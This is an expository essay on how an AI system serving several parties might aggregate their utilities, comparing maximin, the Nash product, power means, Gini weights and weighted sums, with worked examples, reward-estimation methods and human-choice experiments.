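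Maximin also has a problem with death, because it needs a utility level for every person, including anyone who may die. Hibbard considers replacing his average with the minimum and finds no satisfactory number for the dead. If a dead person's utility is 0, or stays at its last value before death, the system may be unable to raise the minimum. If the dead are left out of the calculation, the system can raise the minimum by letting the least satisfied person die. He prefers to average a function f of the ratings that rises more slowly at higher values, so that gains to the badly off count for more. Using the square root for f breaks the tie in the scaled example, where Q now scores 2.39 and P scores 2.

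### Equalising the variance

The range depends only on a party's best and worst options. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose using the variance instead, which is the average squared distance from the party's mean utility. They divide each party's utilities by the square root of the variance, which gives every party the same variance. They mainly study how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, but they present comparing utilities between people as the same formal problem.

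They were answering Sen's complaint that other rules are just as symmetrical as the 0-to-1 rule, and that nothing favours one over another. Sen's alternative amounts to equalising the distance from each party's mean utility to its minimum. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalise the distance from the mean to the maximum instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge such rules by a principle of "equal say", under which parties with equal standing should have equal influence. One test is that when two parties have exactly opposite preferences, neither should count for more than the other.

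A and M are such a pair, since M's scaled values are A's turned upside down. Sen's rule gives A more influence than M and selects P, while Sepielli's gives M more influence and selects Q. Under both the 0-to-1 rule and equal variance, A and M cancel out and B is indifferent between P and Q, so P and Q tie.

Equalising the parties' ranges and equalising their variances give different results when their utilities are distributed differently across the options. Suppose one party gives five of ten options 1 and the other five 0, while a second gives one option 1, another 0, and the remaining eight values close to 0.5. Both have the same range, but in a choice among those eight, the first party's utility can differ by a whole unit while the second's barely changes. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.22, so equalising them more than doubles the second party's influence relative to the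 first.

In a more extreme case from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. If both theories have the same range, a single lie is as bad on the second theory as those ten billion lives are on the first, so Sophie should not lie to a murderer to save her family.

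Variance also depends on the list of options. If the designer rescales the utilities for each decision, the rankings can form a cycle. With only two options, any rule that gives every party the same spread also gives every party the same difference in utility between the two, so adding up the utilities is equivalent to a majority vote and can produce the same cycles. Using one fixed scale for all decisions avoids this and allows some decisions to matter more to a party than others. But the designer must then know how each party's utilities are distributed over every option that might arise, and how likely each option is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that this is much harder to use in practice, because they are offering a standard of correctness, not a procedure.

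One party may have more at stake than the others, and a rule that gives everyone the same spread hides this. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how the things being compared actually compare. Equal say may still be a reasonable way to share influence when nobody knows the true comparison. Equal variance provides only a common unit, so a designer who wants to use maximin must still decide where each party's scale starts.

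The remaining option is to use only each party's ranking of the policies, which stays the same when its utilities are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. Alamdari and colleagues adapt voting rules to work with these rankings. As with majority rule, strength of preference no longer counts. Rankings also lack the utility levels used in maximin to identify the worst-off party.

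### Estimating each party's rewards from comparisons

In practice, a designer will rarely have a table of utilities to rescale, and for a language model will usually have only people's comparisons between pairs of responses. Zhong and colleagues show how to estimate a separate reward function for each party from such data, provided that every comparison carries a label saying which party it came from. They assume that a party prefers response x to response y with probability

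1 / (1 + e^−(R(x) − R(y))),

where R is that party's reward function. If the rewards are equal, the party picks each response half the time. A difference of 1 leads it to pick the better one about 73% of the time. The method then has four steps:

1. Describe each prompt and response by a list of d features, for instance the internal representation that a pretrained model computes. A party's reward is a weighted total of the features plus a constant.
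2. Assume that the parties' feature weights are all combinations of the same r underlying patterns, with r much smaller than d. Find the patterns and the combinations that make the observed answers most probable. Data from every party help to identify the shared patterns, while each party keeps its own combination.
3. Around each party's estimate, mark out the set of reward functions that remain plausible given the data.
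4. Score every policy by the welfare it would bring under the least favourable of those reward functions, and choose the policy with the best score.

The comparisons appear to supply the common unit that choices could not, but a larger reward difference may reflect more careful answering instead of a stronger preference. A party that picks one response 95% of the time gets a reward difference of about 2.9, against 1 for a party that picks it 73% of the time. A machine that always gave the same answer would seem to have an infinitely strong preference, and only the method's cap on the feature weights would keep its estimated rewards finite.

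The constant is a further assumption. It cancels out of every comparison, so no amount of comparison data can determine it, and Zhong and colleagues warn that its value can change which policy is best. They use the same constant for all parties. In the three-party example, the sum and maximin still choose the same policies when the same number is added to every figure, but the Nash product switches from Q to P among the unmixed policies once that number exceeds 4. Giving each party a separate constant would fit the comparisons equally well, but it could change who counts as the worst off and therefore which policy maximin chooses.

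### Why pooling loses the disagreement

Zhong and colleagues give a small example of what happens without party labels. Half the population gives three responses X, Y and Z rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0. The other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled data, every response beats every other exactly half the time, so a single reward function must rate them equally. A random or arbitrary tie-break may then select X or Z, which leaves half the population with 0. With labels, the designer can estimate the two reward functions separately, and maximin and the Nash product then both select Y, which gives each half 1/2. The labels make no difference to a designer who wants to maximise the sum, because all three responses have the same total.

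Zhong and colleagues test this in a simulation with 24 parties in three groups of eight, and three situations with nine possible actions in each. Half the parties in each group supply twice as many comparisons as the rest. The method that keeps the labels comes closest to the best possible Nash product at every sample size, from 150 comparisons per party to 3,000. Estimating each party's rewards in isolation improves with more data but remains less accurate by this measure. Pooling falls far short of the best product however much data there is, even when every party has the same total influence on the pooled estimate. Zhong and colleagues built the groups to disagree, so the simulation shows that pooling can fail badly, but not how often it does in real data. They also assume that the labels are known and the answers are honest. When there are no labels, a method called MaxMin-RLHF estimates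 the groups from the answers.

### What estimation error does to the minimum

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best achievable by at most a constant times

C · √( (r² + d·r²·log d / K + log(K/δ)) / N ),

where K is the number of parties and N the number of comparisons from each. C measures how poorly the data cover what the best policy does, for whichever party has the worst coverage. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. When parties supply different amounts of data, N is the smallest amount, so one party with few comparisons weakens the guarantee for all.

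Zhong and colleagues prove the same bound for the Nash product (in its n-th-root form), the average and the minimum. The minimum does no worse because, if every party's estimated utility is within some distance of the truth, the lowest estimate is within that distance of the lowest true utility.

The guarantee limits the size of the loss, but maximin can still often choose the wrong policy. Suppose each of the nine figures in the three-party example is independently off by 1, with up and down equally likely. The lowest estimate under R is then 3 unless all three errors are upward, so it is too low seven times out of eight. Under Q, M's figure is well below the others, so the lowest estimate is 2 or 4 with equal probability. Maximin therefore selects Q instead of R in 7 cases out of 16, or about 44%. The same errors put Q's total above P's in only 7 cases out of 64, partly because errors in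 a total tend to cancel out. Under maximin, noise most disadvantages policies that treat the parties equally, because a downward error for any one party lowers the minimum.

Scoring policies by the least favourable plausible rewards guards against overconfident estimates, but it makes parties with little data look worse off than they are. Suppose the designer has many comparisons from A and M and subtracts 0.5 from their utilities to be safe, but has few from B and subtracts 4. The lowest values become 0.5 for P, 2 for Q and 0 for R, so maximin selects Q. B has the lowest figure under both Q and R, although M is actually worse off than B under Q and everyone is equally well off under R. Collecting more comparisons from B would correct this and improve the result more than collecting the same number from A or M.

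## Choosing between maximin and its rivals

Even with good estimates on a common scale, the equal-weight sum selects P in the three-party example, the Nash product selects Q and maximin selects R. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades over a similar choice about how to organise a society, and the best-known argument for maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls.

### Rawls's original position

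Rawls asks what principles people would agree on if they didn't know who they were going to be. He calls this imaginary situation the original position and the lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the original position as a general agreement among representatives of all adult members of a society, whereas earlier philosophers relied on one impartial person's judgement.

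People behind the veil can't tilt the rules in their own favour. As *Cultural theory and political philosophy* summarises the argument, Rawls expected them to play safe and make the worst position in society as good as possible. His difference principle therefore permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

In the three-party example, a person behind the veil could turn out to be A, B or M. Policy P might leave them with 1 and Q might leave them with 3, but R guarantees 4, so a cautious person chooses R.

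Rawls thought maximin was reasonable only under certain conditions: people have no sound basis for probabilities, care little about getting more than the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives with outcomes they could not accept. He later said the first condition matters least. He thought the other two hold in the original position, where people's whole lives are at stake and they cannot renegotiate.

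It is harder to see why they would hold in the example. A guaranteed 4 would have to be so satisfactory that 6 or 10 would add little, and 3 would have to be intolerable. But if 10 is hardly better than 4 for A, the 10 in A's column should be a number closer to 4.

### Harsanyi's reply

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In one example, a person in New York can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the person should stay in New York, however small the risk.

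When maximin is used to decide between people, a tiny loss to the worst-off person outweighs any gain to everyone else. Suppose a new policy gives A, B and M utilities of 400, 400 and 3.99. Maximin still selects R, which gives them 4 each, because M would lose a hundredth of a unit. The real alternatives to R are less lopsided. Switching from R to Q takes one unit from M and gives A and B two each, while switching from R to P takes three units from M and gives A and B a total of eight. Someone could reject maximin because of the extreme case and still think R is the right choice among these three policies.

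Harsanyi thinks that a person behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility. Expected utility is 5.67 under P, 5 under Q and 4 under R, so the person chooses P, which also has the highest equal-weight sum.

Rawls has a partial defence, because he never meant the difference principle to govern every decision. In the passage quoted by *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, it applies to the distribution of income and wealth and to the design of organisations. A principle of equal basic liberties also takes priority over it. This defence answers the Chicago job example, but it helps the designer of a maximin system less, because such a system would apply the rule to utilities in every decision it makes. Harsanyi accepted maximin as a useful rule of thumb in some fields, such as the theory of taxation, but not as a basic principle of morality.

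### Choosing without probabilities

*The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* notes that much of the debate concerns whether Rawls can justify denying people behind the veil any probabilities. Even without probabilities, maximin is only one possible rule. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for decisions under ignorance, and they do not all favour R.

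| Rule | What the rule compares | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities (Laplace) | Average utility | **5.67** | 5 | 4 |
| Maximin (Wald) | Lowest utility | 1 | 3 | **4** |
| Minimax regret (Savage) | Largest regret, where less is better | **3** | 4 | 6 |
| Hurwicz, with equal weights | Average of the best and worst utilities | **5.5** | 4.5 | 4 |

Regret is how much less a person gets than the best that any policy offers someone in their position. Someone who turns out to be M under P gets 1 when they could have had 4, so their regret is 3. The Hurwicz rule lets the chooser set the weight on the worst outcome. It selects P if that weight is below two-thirds and R if it is above.

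A person who uses probabilities would have to be very pessimistic to choose R. If they think they are equally likely to be A or B, they prefer R to both alternatives only when they put the chance of being M above two-thirds.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals rather than decision theory. On this account, Rawls leaves out probabilities because he wants to model people as autonomous and bound by reciprocity, while Harsanyi assumes an equal chance of being each person to express an ideal of impersonality, in which it doesn't matter whose utility is whose. If Moehler is right, a better theory of choice under ignorance won't tell a designer which objective to use. The designer has to decide whether M can reasonably object to receiving 1 so that others can have more, or whether the higher total justifies this to M.

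### When maximin ties

Maximin can also rank a policy equal to one that dominates it, which even its supporters should want to avoid. This happens in the three-party example when the system may randomise.

On the 0-to-1 scale, where P is (1, 1, 0), Q is (1/3, 1, 2/3) and R is (0, 0, 1), several mixtures reach the highest possible minimum of 0.5:

| Mixture | Values from 0 to 1 | Original utilities |
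|---|---|---|
| Half P, half R | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (7, 5, 2.5) |
| Three-quarters Q, one-quarter P | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | (7, 6, 2.5) |

The second mixture gives B one more unit and leaves A and M no worse off, but maximin on the 0-to-1 scale ranks the two equally. A range of mixtures between them also tie, and only the one at the end, with no R in it, is Pareto-optimal. An optimiser that maximises only the minimum may stop at any of the tied mixtures.

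Amartya Sen raised this objection to Rawls's difference principle in 1970, and a common reply is to adopt leximin. According to *Original position arguments*, Derek Parfit and Philippe Van Parijs both thought that Rawls's own argument supports this version better. Sorted from lowest to highest, the two lists are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1). They tie in the first two places, so leximin selects the mixture of Q and P, which has the higher value in the third.

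A leximin choice is always Pareto-optimal. If another policy gave someone more and no one less, its sorted list would be at least as high in every place and higher in at least one, so leximin would rank it higher. But leximin does not answer Harsanyi's objection, because it takes the other parties into account only when the worst-off are exactly level. Exact ties are rare when utilities are estimated. If an error of 0.001 lowers M's estimated utility under the mixture of Q and P, the minimum there falls to 0.499, so leximin selects the mixture of P and R instead and B loses a full unit.

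A simpler fix is to maximise the minimum plus a small multiple of the total. Any positive multiple favours the mixture of Q and P in the tied example. The multiple also determines how much the total must rise to justify a given loss to the worst-off party. With the original utilities, this rule chooses Q over R only once the multiple exceeds one-third.

### Objectives in between

The Nash product and the other power means also give such losses a weight, which the exponent p determines. Under a power mean, a small gain to a party with utility u counts in proportion to u raised to the power p − 1. If one party has half the utility of another, a small gain counts equally for both at p = 1. For the poorer party, it counts twice as much at p = 0 (the Nash product), four times as much at p = −1 and sixteen times as much at p = −3.

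Any finite p avoids the extreme case. The Nash product ranks (400, 400, 3.99) well above (4, 4, 4), and every power mean with p above about −439 also ranks it higher. But the Nash product can still give great importance to very small amounts near its zero point. Raising M's utility from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the product, just as raising A's from 10 to 20 would.

Power means also offer a middle ground between Rawls's and Harsanyi's rules for choosing in the original position. A cautious person with an equal chance of being A, B or M could rank policies by a power mean, with a lower p for greater caution. Among the unmixed policies, they would choose R only if p were below about −3.1. But utilities inferred from gambles, like the ones offered to M earlier, already reflect each party's attitude to risk. Lowering p to represent greater caution would count caution twice, so the designer needs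 a different reason for a low p, such as the view that fairness matters in itself.

A generalised Gini function uses fixed weights instead of an exponent. The designer sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and attaches the largest weight to the lowest, the next largest to the second-lowest, and so on:

G(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎,

where u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility, the weights are positive and add up to 1, and each weight is smaller than the one before. The weights go to places in the ranking, so no party has a weight of its own. Three sets of weights give three different choices:

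| Weights (lowest, middle, highest) | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | **5.0** | 4.8 | 4 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 4.3 | **4.5** | 4 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 2.9 | 3.9 | **4** |

M is never better off than A or B in this table, so a weight for the lowest place works much like a weight for M. The two can lead to different choices if we add a policy T, which gives A, B and M utilities of 2, 6 and 9. Suppose the designer gives M a personal weight of 0.7 and the others 0.15 each. R scores highest among the original three policies, but T scores 7.5 and replaces it, even though M is the best-off party under T. With rank weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, from worst-off to best-off, A gets the largest weight under T. T then scores only 3.5, and the designer still chooses R.

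Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this function because they consider the sum unfair to some users and maximin inefficient. They give three reasons for calling it fair:

- A gain to any party raises the score.
- Exchanging the parties' names changes nothing.
- Moving some utility from a better-off party to a worse-off one raises the score, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

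Maximin lacks the last property. Moving one unit from A to B under P gives (9, 7, 1), which leaves the minimum at 1 but raises the Gini score with the middle set of weights from 4.3 to 4.4.

The weights also make it easy to see how large a gain to the best-off party would justify a loss to the worst-off. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the gain must exceed seven units to justify a loss of one unit. But the function requires stronger assumptions about the utilities than the sum or maximin does, because the designer must be able to compare both their levels, to sort the parties, and their differences, to add the utilities up.

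### A short list of policies

A designer who cannot justify a particular p could instead find a small set of policies that includes a good one for every p. Kim and colleagues call such a set a portfolio. It is α-approximate if, for every p from minus infinity to 1, some policy in the set achieves at least a fraction α of the highest power mean any available policy can reach.

In the three-party example, Q alone is a 0.75-approximate portfolio among the unmixed policies. It does worst on maximin, where it scores 3 against R's 4. Adding R raises the guarantee to 0.88, because the portfolio then does worst on the average, where Q scores 5 against P's 5.67. A guarantee of 0.9 requires all three policies.

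In practice the policies aren't listed in advance, and each value of p calls for a separate optimisation. The method of Kim and colleagues keeps the number of optimisations manageable:

1. Start at p = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of parties. With three parties and α = 0.9, this is about −10.4. The best policy for this p also reaches the share α for every lower p, including maximin.
2. Search upwards, by repeatedly halving an interval, for a higher p up to which that policy still certainly reaches the share α.
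3. Find the best policy for the new p, add it to the portfolio, and repeat until p reaches 1.

The power mean of a fixed list of utilities never falls as p rises, so the search can cover a whole interval of p values by checking its ends. If a policy's score at the lower end is at least α times the best score at the upper end, then its score is at least α times the best possible at every p in between.

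The number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parties. Moving the zero point of the reward scale does change it, because κ becomes very large if some rewards are close to zero.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on three problems. The first was a simulated taxi serving four routes, and the second was the allocation of aid to twelve groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster. The third used data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation whose health workers can phone only some of the mothers in its programme each week. The figures below are the share of the best score that each set of policies achieves at its worst p.

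| Problem | Number of policies | Portfolio | Best policies for random values of p | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 2 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.568 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The method beats random values of p narrowly in the health problem and by a wide margin in the taxi problem, but it needs many optimisations. A five-policy portfolio for disaster aid took 62, while a variant that always tests the middle of the interval that looks worst covered took five and reached 0.921 instead of 1.000. In all three problems the methods chose from a finite set of policies trained beforehand, so the scores compare each portfolio with the best policy in that set. The guarantee also assumes exact optimisation. One taxi portfolio with a target of 0.9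 reached only 0.87, probably because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best policy.

The guarantee applies to the welfare score, and a small loss in the score can come with a large loss to one party. Q achieves 88% of P's average, but A gets 6 under Q and 10 under P. Staff who choose from a portfolio should therefore see what each group receives under each policy. Kim and colleagues display their results for the health programme this way. Someone still has to choose, perhaps by a vote on p.

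### What people choose when they help others

Experiments on what people choose can show whether a system's users would find its choices reasonable, though not which objective is right. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (2020), Gates, Griffiths and Dragan asked people in the United States to imagine a hotel manager who can serve only one kind of drink to two guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. For example, one drink might give the guests 5 and 8, and another 4 and 11. The first is better under maximin, while the second has the higher sum.

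Each participant made 20 such choices. The researchers then estimated which of four rules best fitted each person's choices: maximin, the sum, maximax, or a preference for equality.

| Version | Participants | Maximin fits best | Sum fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant is the manager | 36 | 83% | 3% |
| A robot is the manager | 35 | 63% | 17% |
| A robot serves two friends | 35 | 83% | 9% |
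| A robot serves two strangers | 34 | 71% | 6% |
| The participant is a guest, but doesn't know which | 33 | 48% | 18% |

Maximin fitted best in every version. Support was weaker in the last version, which imitates the veil of ignorance, but the difference between versions was not statistically significant. Participants in that version talked less about fairness and more as if they were gambling or giving a present. One participant wrote that one of the two guests "might as well be very happy".

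In another experiment, people served two or three drinks in a row to the same guests. Their choices of individual drinks fitted maximin less closely, but maximin described the totals well. For two drinks, it best fitted the combined choices of 87% of the 24 participants. People apparently let one guest do badly for a while if that guest's total would still be acceptable. This gives some support for applying maximin to the parties' returns over a whole run instead of to their rewards at each step.

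With only two guests, though, the worst-off person is half the group, so the experiment can't show whether people would sacrifice the interests of many to help one, the case that troubled Harsanyi. The utilities were small positive numbers, and nobody gained or lost anything by their choices. Gates and colleagues also review earlier studies with different results. In one, economics students chose the highest total more often than other students did. In another, participants accepted a Pareto-dominated outcome for the sake of equality, leaving an item unallocated so that two people would have 49 and 48 instead of 49 and 53.

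### What people choose for an AI system behind the veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested whether people choose differently when they don't know their own position. They recruited 2,508 people across five online studies and kept 2,101 after excluding those who had misunderstood the task. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different quality, with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were computer programs, though participants in most of the studies believed these were people.

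Each participant chose the principle the assistant would follow, either collecting trees for the most disadvantaged players or collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. The control group learned which field they had before choosing, while the others learned it only afterwards.

| Study | Recruited | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the disadvantaged |
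|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played a live harvesting game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels read only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half the control group had chosen to help the disadvantaged, about 72% of those behind the veil would have done so. The estimate from study 1 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect.

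After the round, the researchers gave each participant a random new field and asked which principle they would choose next time. Some had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now had a good field, so repeating that choice would cost them money in a further round. In study 2, 66% of the people in this position who had first chosen behind the veil repeated their choice, against 30% in the control group. The veil made little difference among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a poor field, of whom 29% repeated their choice with the veil and 33% without it.

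In study 1, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether people mentioned fairness when giving reasons for their choice explained 51.2%. This suggests that people were not mainly playing safe. The result favours Rawls's conclusion but not his reasoning, since the people in his thought experiment choose the safe option out of self-interest. The comparison is somewhat unequal, however, because participants gave their reasons after choosing and may have been justifying the choice.

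The experiments used different comparison groups, which may explain why these results look inconsistent with those of Gates and colleagues, where people seemed to favour maximin less behind the veil. The hotel managers had nothing at stake, whereas the control group in the harvesting task knew which principle would benefit them. Together, the experiments suggest that people favour the worst-off most when they are impartial outsiders, somewhat less when they could be anyone affected, and least when they know their own position.

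Weidinger and colleagues offered participants only two principles, so their studies did not test compromises such as the Nash product. They mention earlier experiments in which people preferred to maximize the total while guaranteeing a minimum. The failure of study 5 also suggests that wording matters, and the phrase "most disadvantaged" invites sympathy. The four studies that found an effect all recruited UK residents. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said they would like to see the work repeated in other cultures and with uses of AI other than harvesting. Their participants also decided individually, whereas those in DeepMind's separate Democratic AI experiment voted as a group.

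### Eckersley's objection to any single objective

Perhaps no formula can be satisfactory. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a single objective that ranks every outcome. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that some widely shared moral judgements contradict one another. One of them concerns four possible worlds, to which the numbers here are only an illustration:

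- World 1 has 100 people, each with a very high welfare of 100.
- World 2 has the same people at 101, plus a vast number of others at 1.
- World 3 has as many people as world 2, all at 2.
- World 4 has as many people as world 3, all at 3.

World 2 seems no worse than world 1, because the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. World 3 seems no worse than world 2, because it replaces great inequality with equality and most people gain. World 4 is better than world 3, because everyone is better off. So world 4 must be better than world 1. Yet many people would say that world 1, where everyone flourishes, is at least as good as world 4, where lives are barely worth living.

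Each objective avoids the contradiction by violating one of these judgements. The sum violates the last because it ranks world 4 higher. The average and maximin violate the first because adding the newcomers lowers both the average and the minimum, which falls from 100 to 1.

This contradiction can't arise among P, Q and R, because the same three parties exist under all of them. It becomes relevant when the system's decisions affect who will exist, for example when someone copies M. Eckersley suspects that similar conflicts arise between welfare, freedom, knowledge and fairness, but he offers no theorem for most of these.

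He considers several replies. One is that present systems act on too small a scale for such puzzles to matter. He answers that a program allocating doctors' time already trades off the length and quality of different people's lives. Another reply is that the system could learn its objective from people. But people's judgements about pairs of outcomes contain the contradiction, so any complete ranking learned from them must violate some of those judgements. Compromise formulas don't remove the contradiction either. One example is softmin, which favours the lowest value but still responds to the others.

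The most practical reply is to accept one unwelcome implication and choose an objective anyway. Eckersley thinks this is irresponsible while people disagree so much about which implication to accept. His objection seems too strict for a system with a fixed set of parties, since its designers may be able to show that it will never face the problematic cases. The objection is more persuasive for a system that can create new parties or let existing ones die.

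Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain. The system could treat some outcomes as impossible to compare, or it could hold a probability that one is better than another. This reduces the contradiction but doesn't remove it. If n judgements form a cycle, every complete ranking violates at least one of them. The probabilities of violating them therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one judgement is violated with probability 1/n or more, which is at least 25% for the four judgements above. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives would be less likely to disempower others.

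Eckersley suggests that an uncertain system could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a sufficient margin, and otherwise ask a human. Suppose a designer is 40% confident in the sum, 35% in the Nash product and 25% in maximin. P is then the policy most likely to be best, at 40%, but it leads Q by only five percentage points, so a system that requires a ten-point lead would ask a human. A system that compared the policies in pairs would instead select Q, which is better than P with a probability of 60%, because both the Nash product and maximin rank it higher, and better than R with a probability of 75%. A designer who avoids choosing an objective must therefore still choose a rule for acting on the uncertainty.

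## Pareto-optimal policies and what the weights do

A designer who prefers a weighted sum to maximin can cite a theorem that Harsanyi published twenty years before he criticized maximin. The theorem doesn't assume a veil of ignorance or an equal chance of being anyone.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, wrote about society as a whole. For a system that acts for several parties, his assumptions are:

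1. Each party ranks gambles by its expected utility.
2. The system ranks gambles by the expected value of some score.
3. If every party is indifferent between two gambles, so is the system.

He showed that the score must then be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

The third assumption is an indifference version of the Pareto principle, as *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes. On its own it permits negative weights, because a system that tried to make everyone miserable would still be indifferent between two options whenever all the parties were. Requiring the system to prefer whatever every party prefers excludes such systems.

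A coin toss between P and Q in the three-party example shows where the sum comes from. The toss gives A, B and M expected utilities of 8, 6 and 2. The system must value it as much as a policy that gives 8, 6 and 2 for certain, by the third assumption. The toss must also score halfway between P and Q, by the second, so the certain policy must too. The same reasoning applies to any mixture of policies in any proportion. Only a score that adds up fixed multiples of the utilities behaves this way. The Nash product does not, because it gives the certain policy 8 × 6 × 2 = 96, while the average of P's 60 and Q's 108 is 84.

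Any other objective therefore violates at least one assumption. In Fan and colleagues' gamble, a coin toss gives two users either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Suppose the alternative gives each of them 0.49 for certain. A maximin system that scores each run separately values the toss at 0 and chooses the alternative, even though both users prefer the toss. If it scores expected returns instead, it chooses the toss, but it values the toss at 0.5 and each possible result at 0, which violates the second assumption.

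Some people will give up the second assumption because they think a fair toss is better than handing the prize to one user. A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, argues that we should instead give up our intuitions about equality, because the assumptions are far more secure. (CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that Moret criticised.) The post also warns that intuitions about how to distribute good things may not apply to utility. This is a good reply to someone who is thinking about money, which is worth less to people who already have plenty, but it is weaker in the case of the toss, where the utilities are given.

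Amartya Sen doubted that the theorem had much to do with utilitarianism, because its utilities describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure how well off they are. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) defend the theorem's relevance against Sen. A designer still needs to decide whether the utilities measure how well off the parties are, because a weighted sum of the wrong quantities does not help them.

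The theorem also does not determine the weights. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* presents a version that adds an assumption of impartiality, meaning that it makes no difference who occupies which position. This assumption leads to equal weights, but only if the parties' utilities are already on the same scale.

### How the weights select a policy

Let a, b and m be the weights of A, B and M. The scores are 10a + 6b + m for P, 6a + 6b + 3m for Q, and 4 for R. Q beats R when 2a + 2b is greater than m, which means that m is below 2/3, since the weights add up to 1. P beats Q when m is less than 2a. The weighted sum therefore selects:

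- R when M's weight is above 2/3
- Q when M's weight is below 2/3 but more than twice A's
- P when M's weight is less than twice A's

If A and B share the remaining weight equally, the results are:

| M's weight | Policy | A gets | B gets | M gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | P | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | Q | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Above 2/3 | R | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Raising M's weight from 0.05 to 0.49 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers A's utility by four units. A weight is therefore not a share of the benefits, since M with 49% of the weight still gets the lowest utility that any of the three policies would give it. If every combination of weights were equally likely, the system would select P two-thirds of the time, Q two-ninths and R one-ninth.

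Shifting weight to B can also change whether the system selects P or Q, although B gets 6 under both. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the system selects P. Moving 0.2 from A to B makes it select Q, so A gets four units less and B gains nothing. Anyone who sets the weights, including voters, should therefore see which policy each set of weights would select.

When M's weight is exactly twice A's and below 2/3, P and Q tie with each other and with every mixture of the two. This is a problem if the parties want a particular compromise. Suppose M's representatives would abandon the project unless M got at least 2. A mixture of P and Q satisfies them only if Q's share is at least half, and no set of weights selects only those mixtures. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests altering the utilities very slightly so that the set of achievable outcomes has a curved edge. Each set of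 weights would then select one point on the edge, and the policy would change gradually as the weights changed.

### Which outcomes a weighted sum can reach

If the system can't randomise, some Pareto-optimal outcomes can't be reached whatever the weights are. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give the example of a taxi that can serve two neighbourhoods and has three time steps left before it has to recharge. A ride takes one step and brings one unit of reward to the neighbourhood where it takes place. Driving to the other neighbourhood also takes one step but brings no reward. The taxi can stay where it is and achieve (3, 0), serve both neighbourhoods and achieve (1, 1), or leave at once and achieve (0, 2).

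None of these outcomes dominates another, but no weights select (1, 1), which scores 1 whatever the weights are. It beats (3, 0) only if the first neighbourhood's weight is below 1/3, and (0, 2) only if that weight is above 1/2, so it can't beat both. Even at a weight of 0.4, where the higher of the other two scores is lowest, both outcomes score 1.2.

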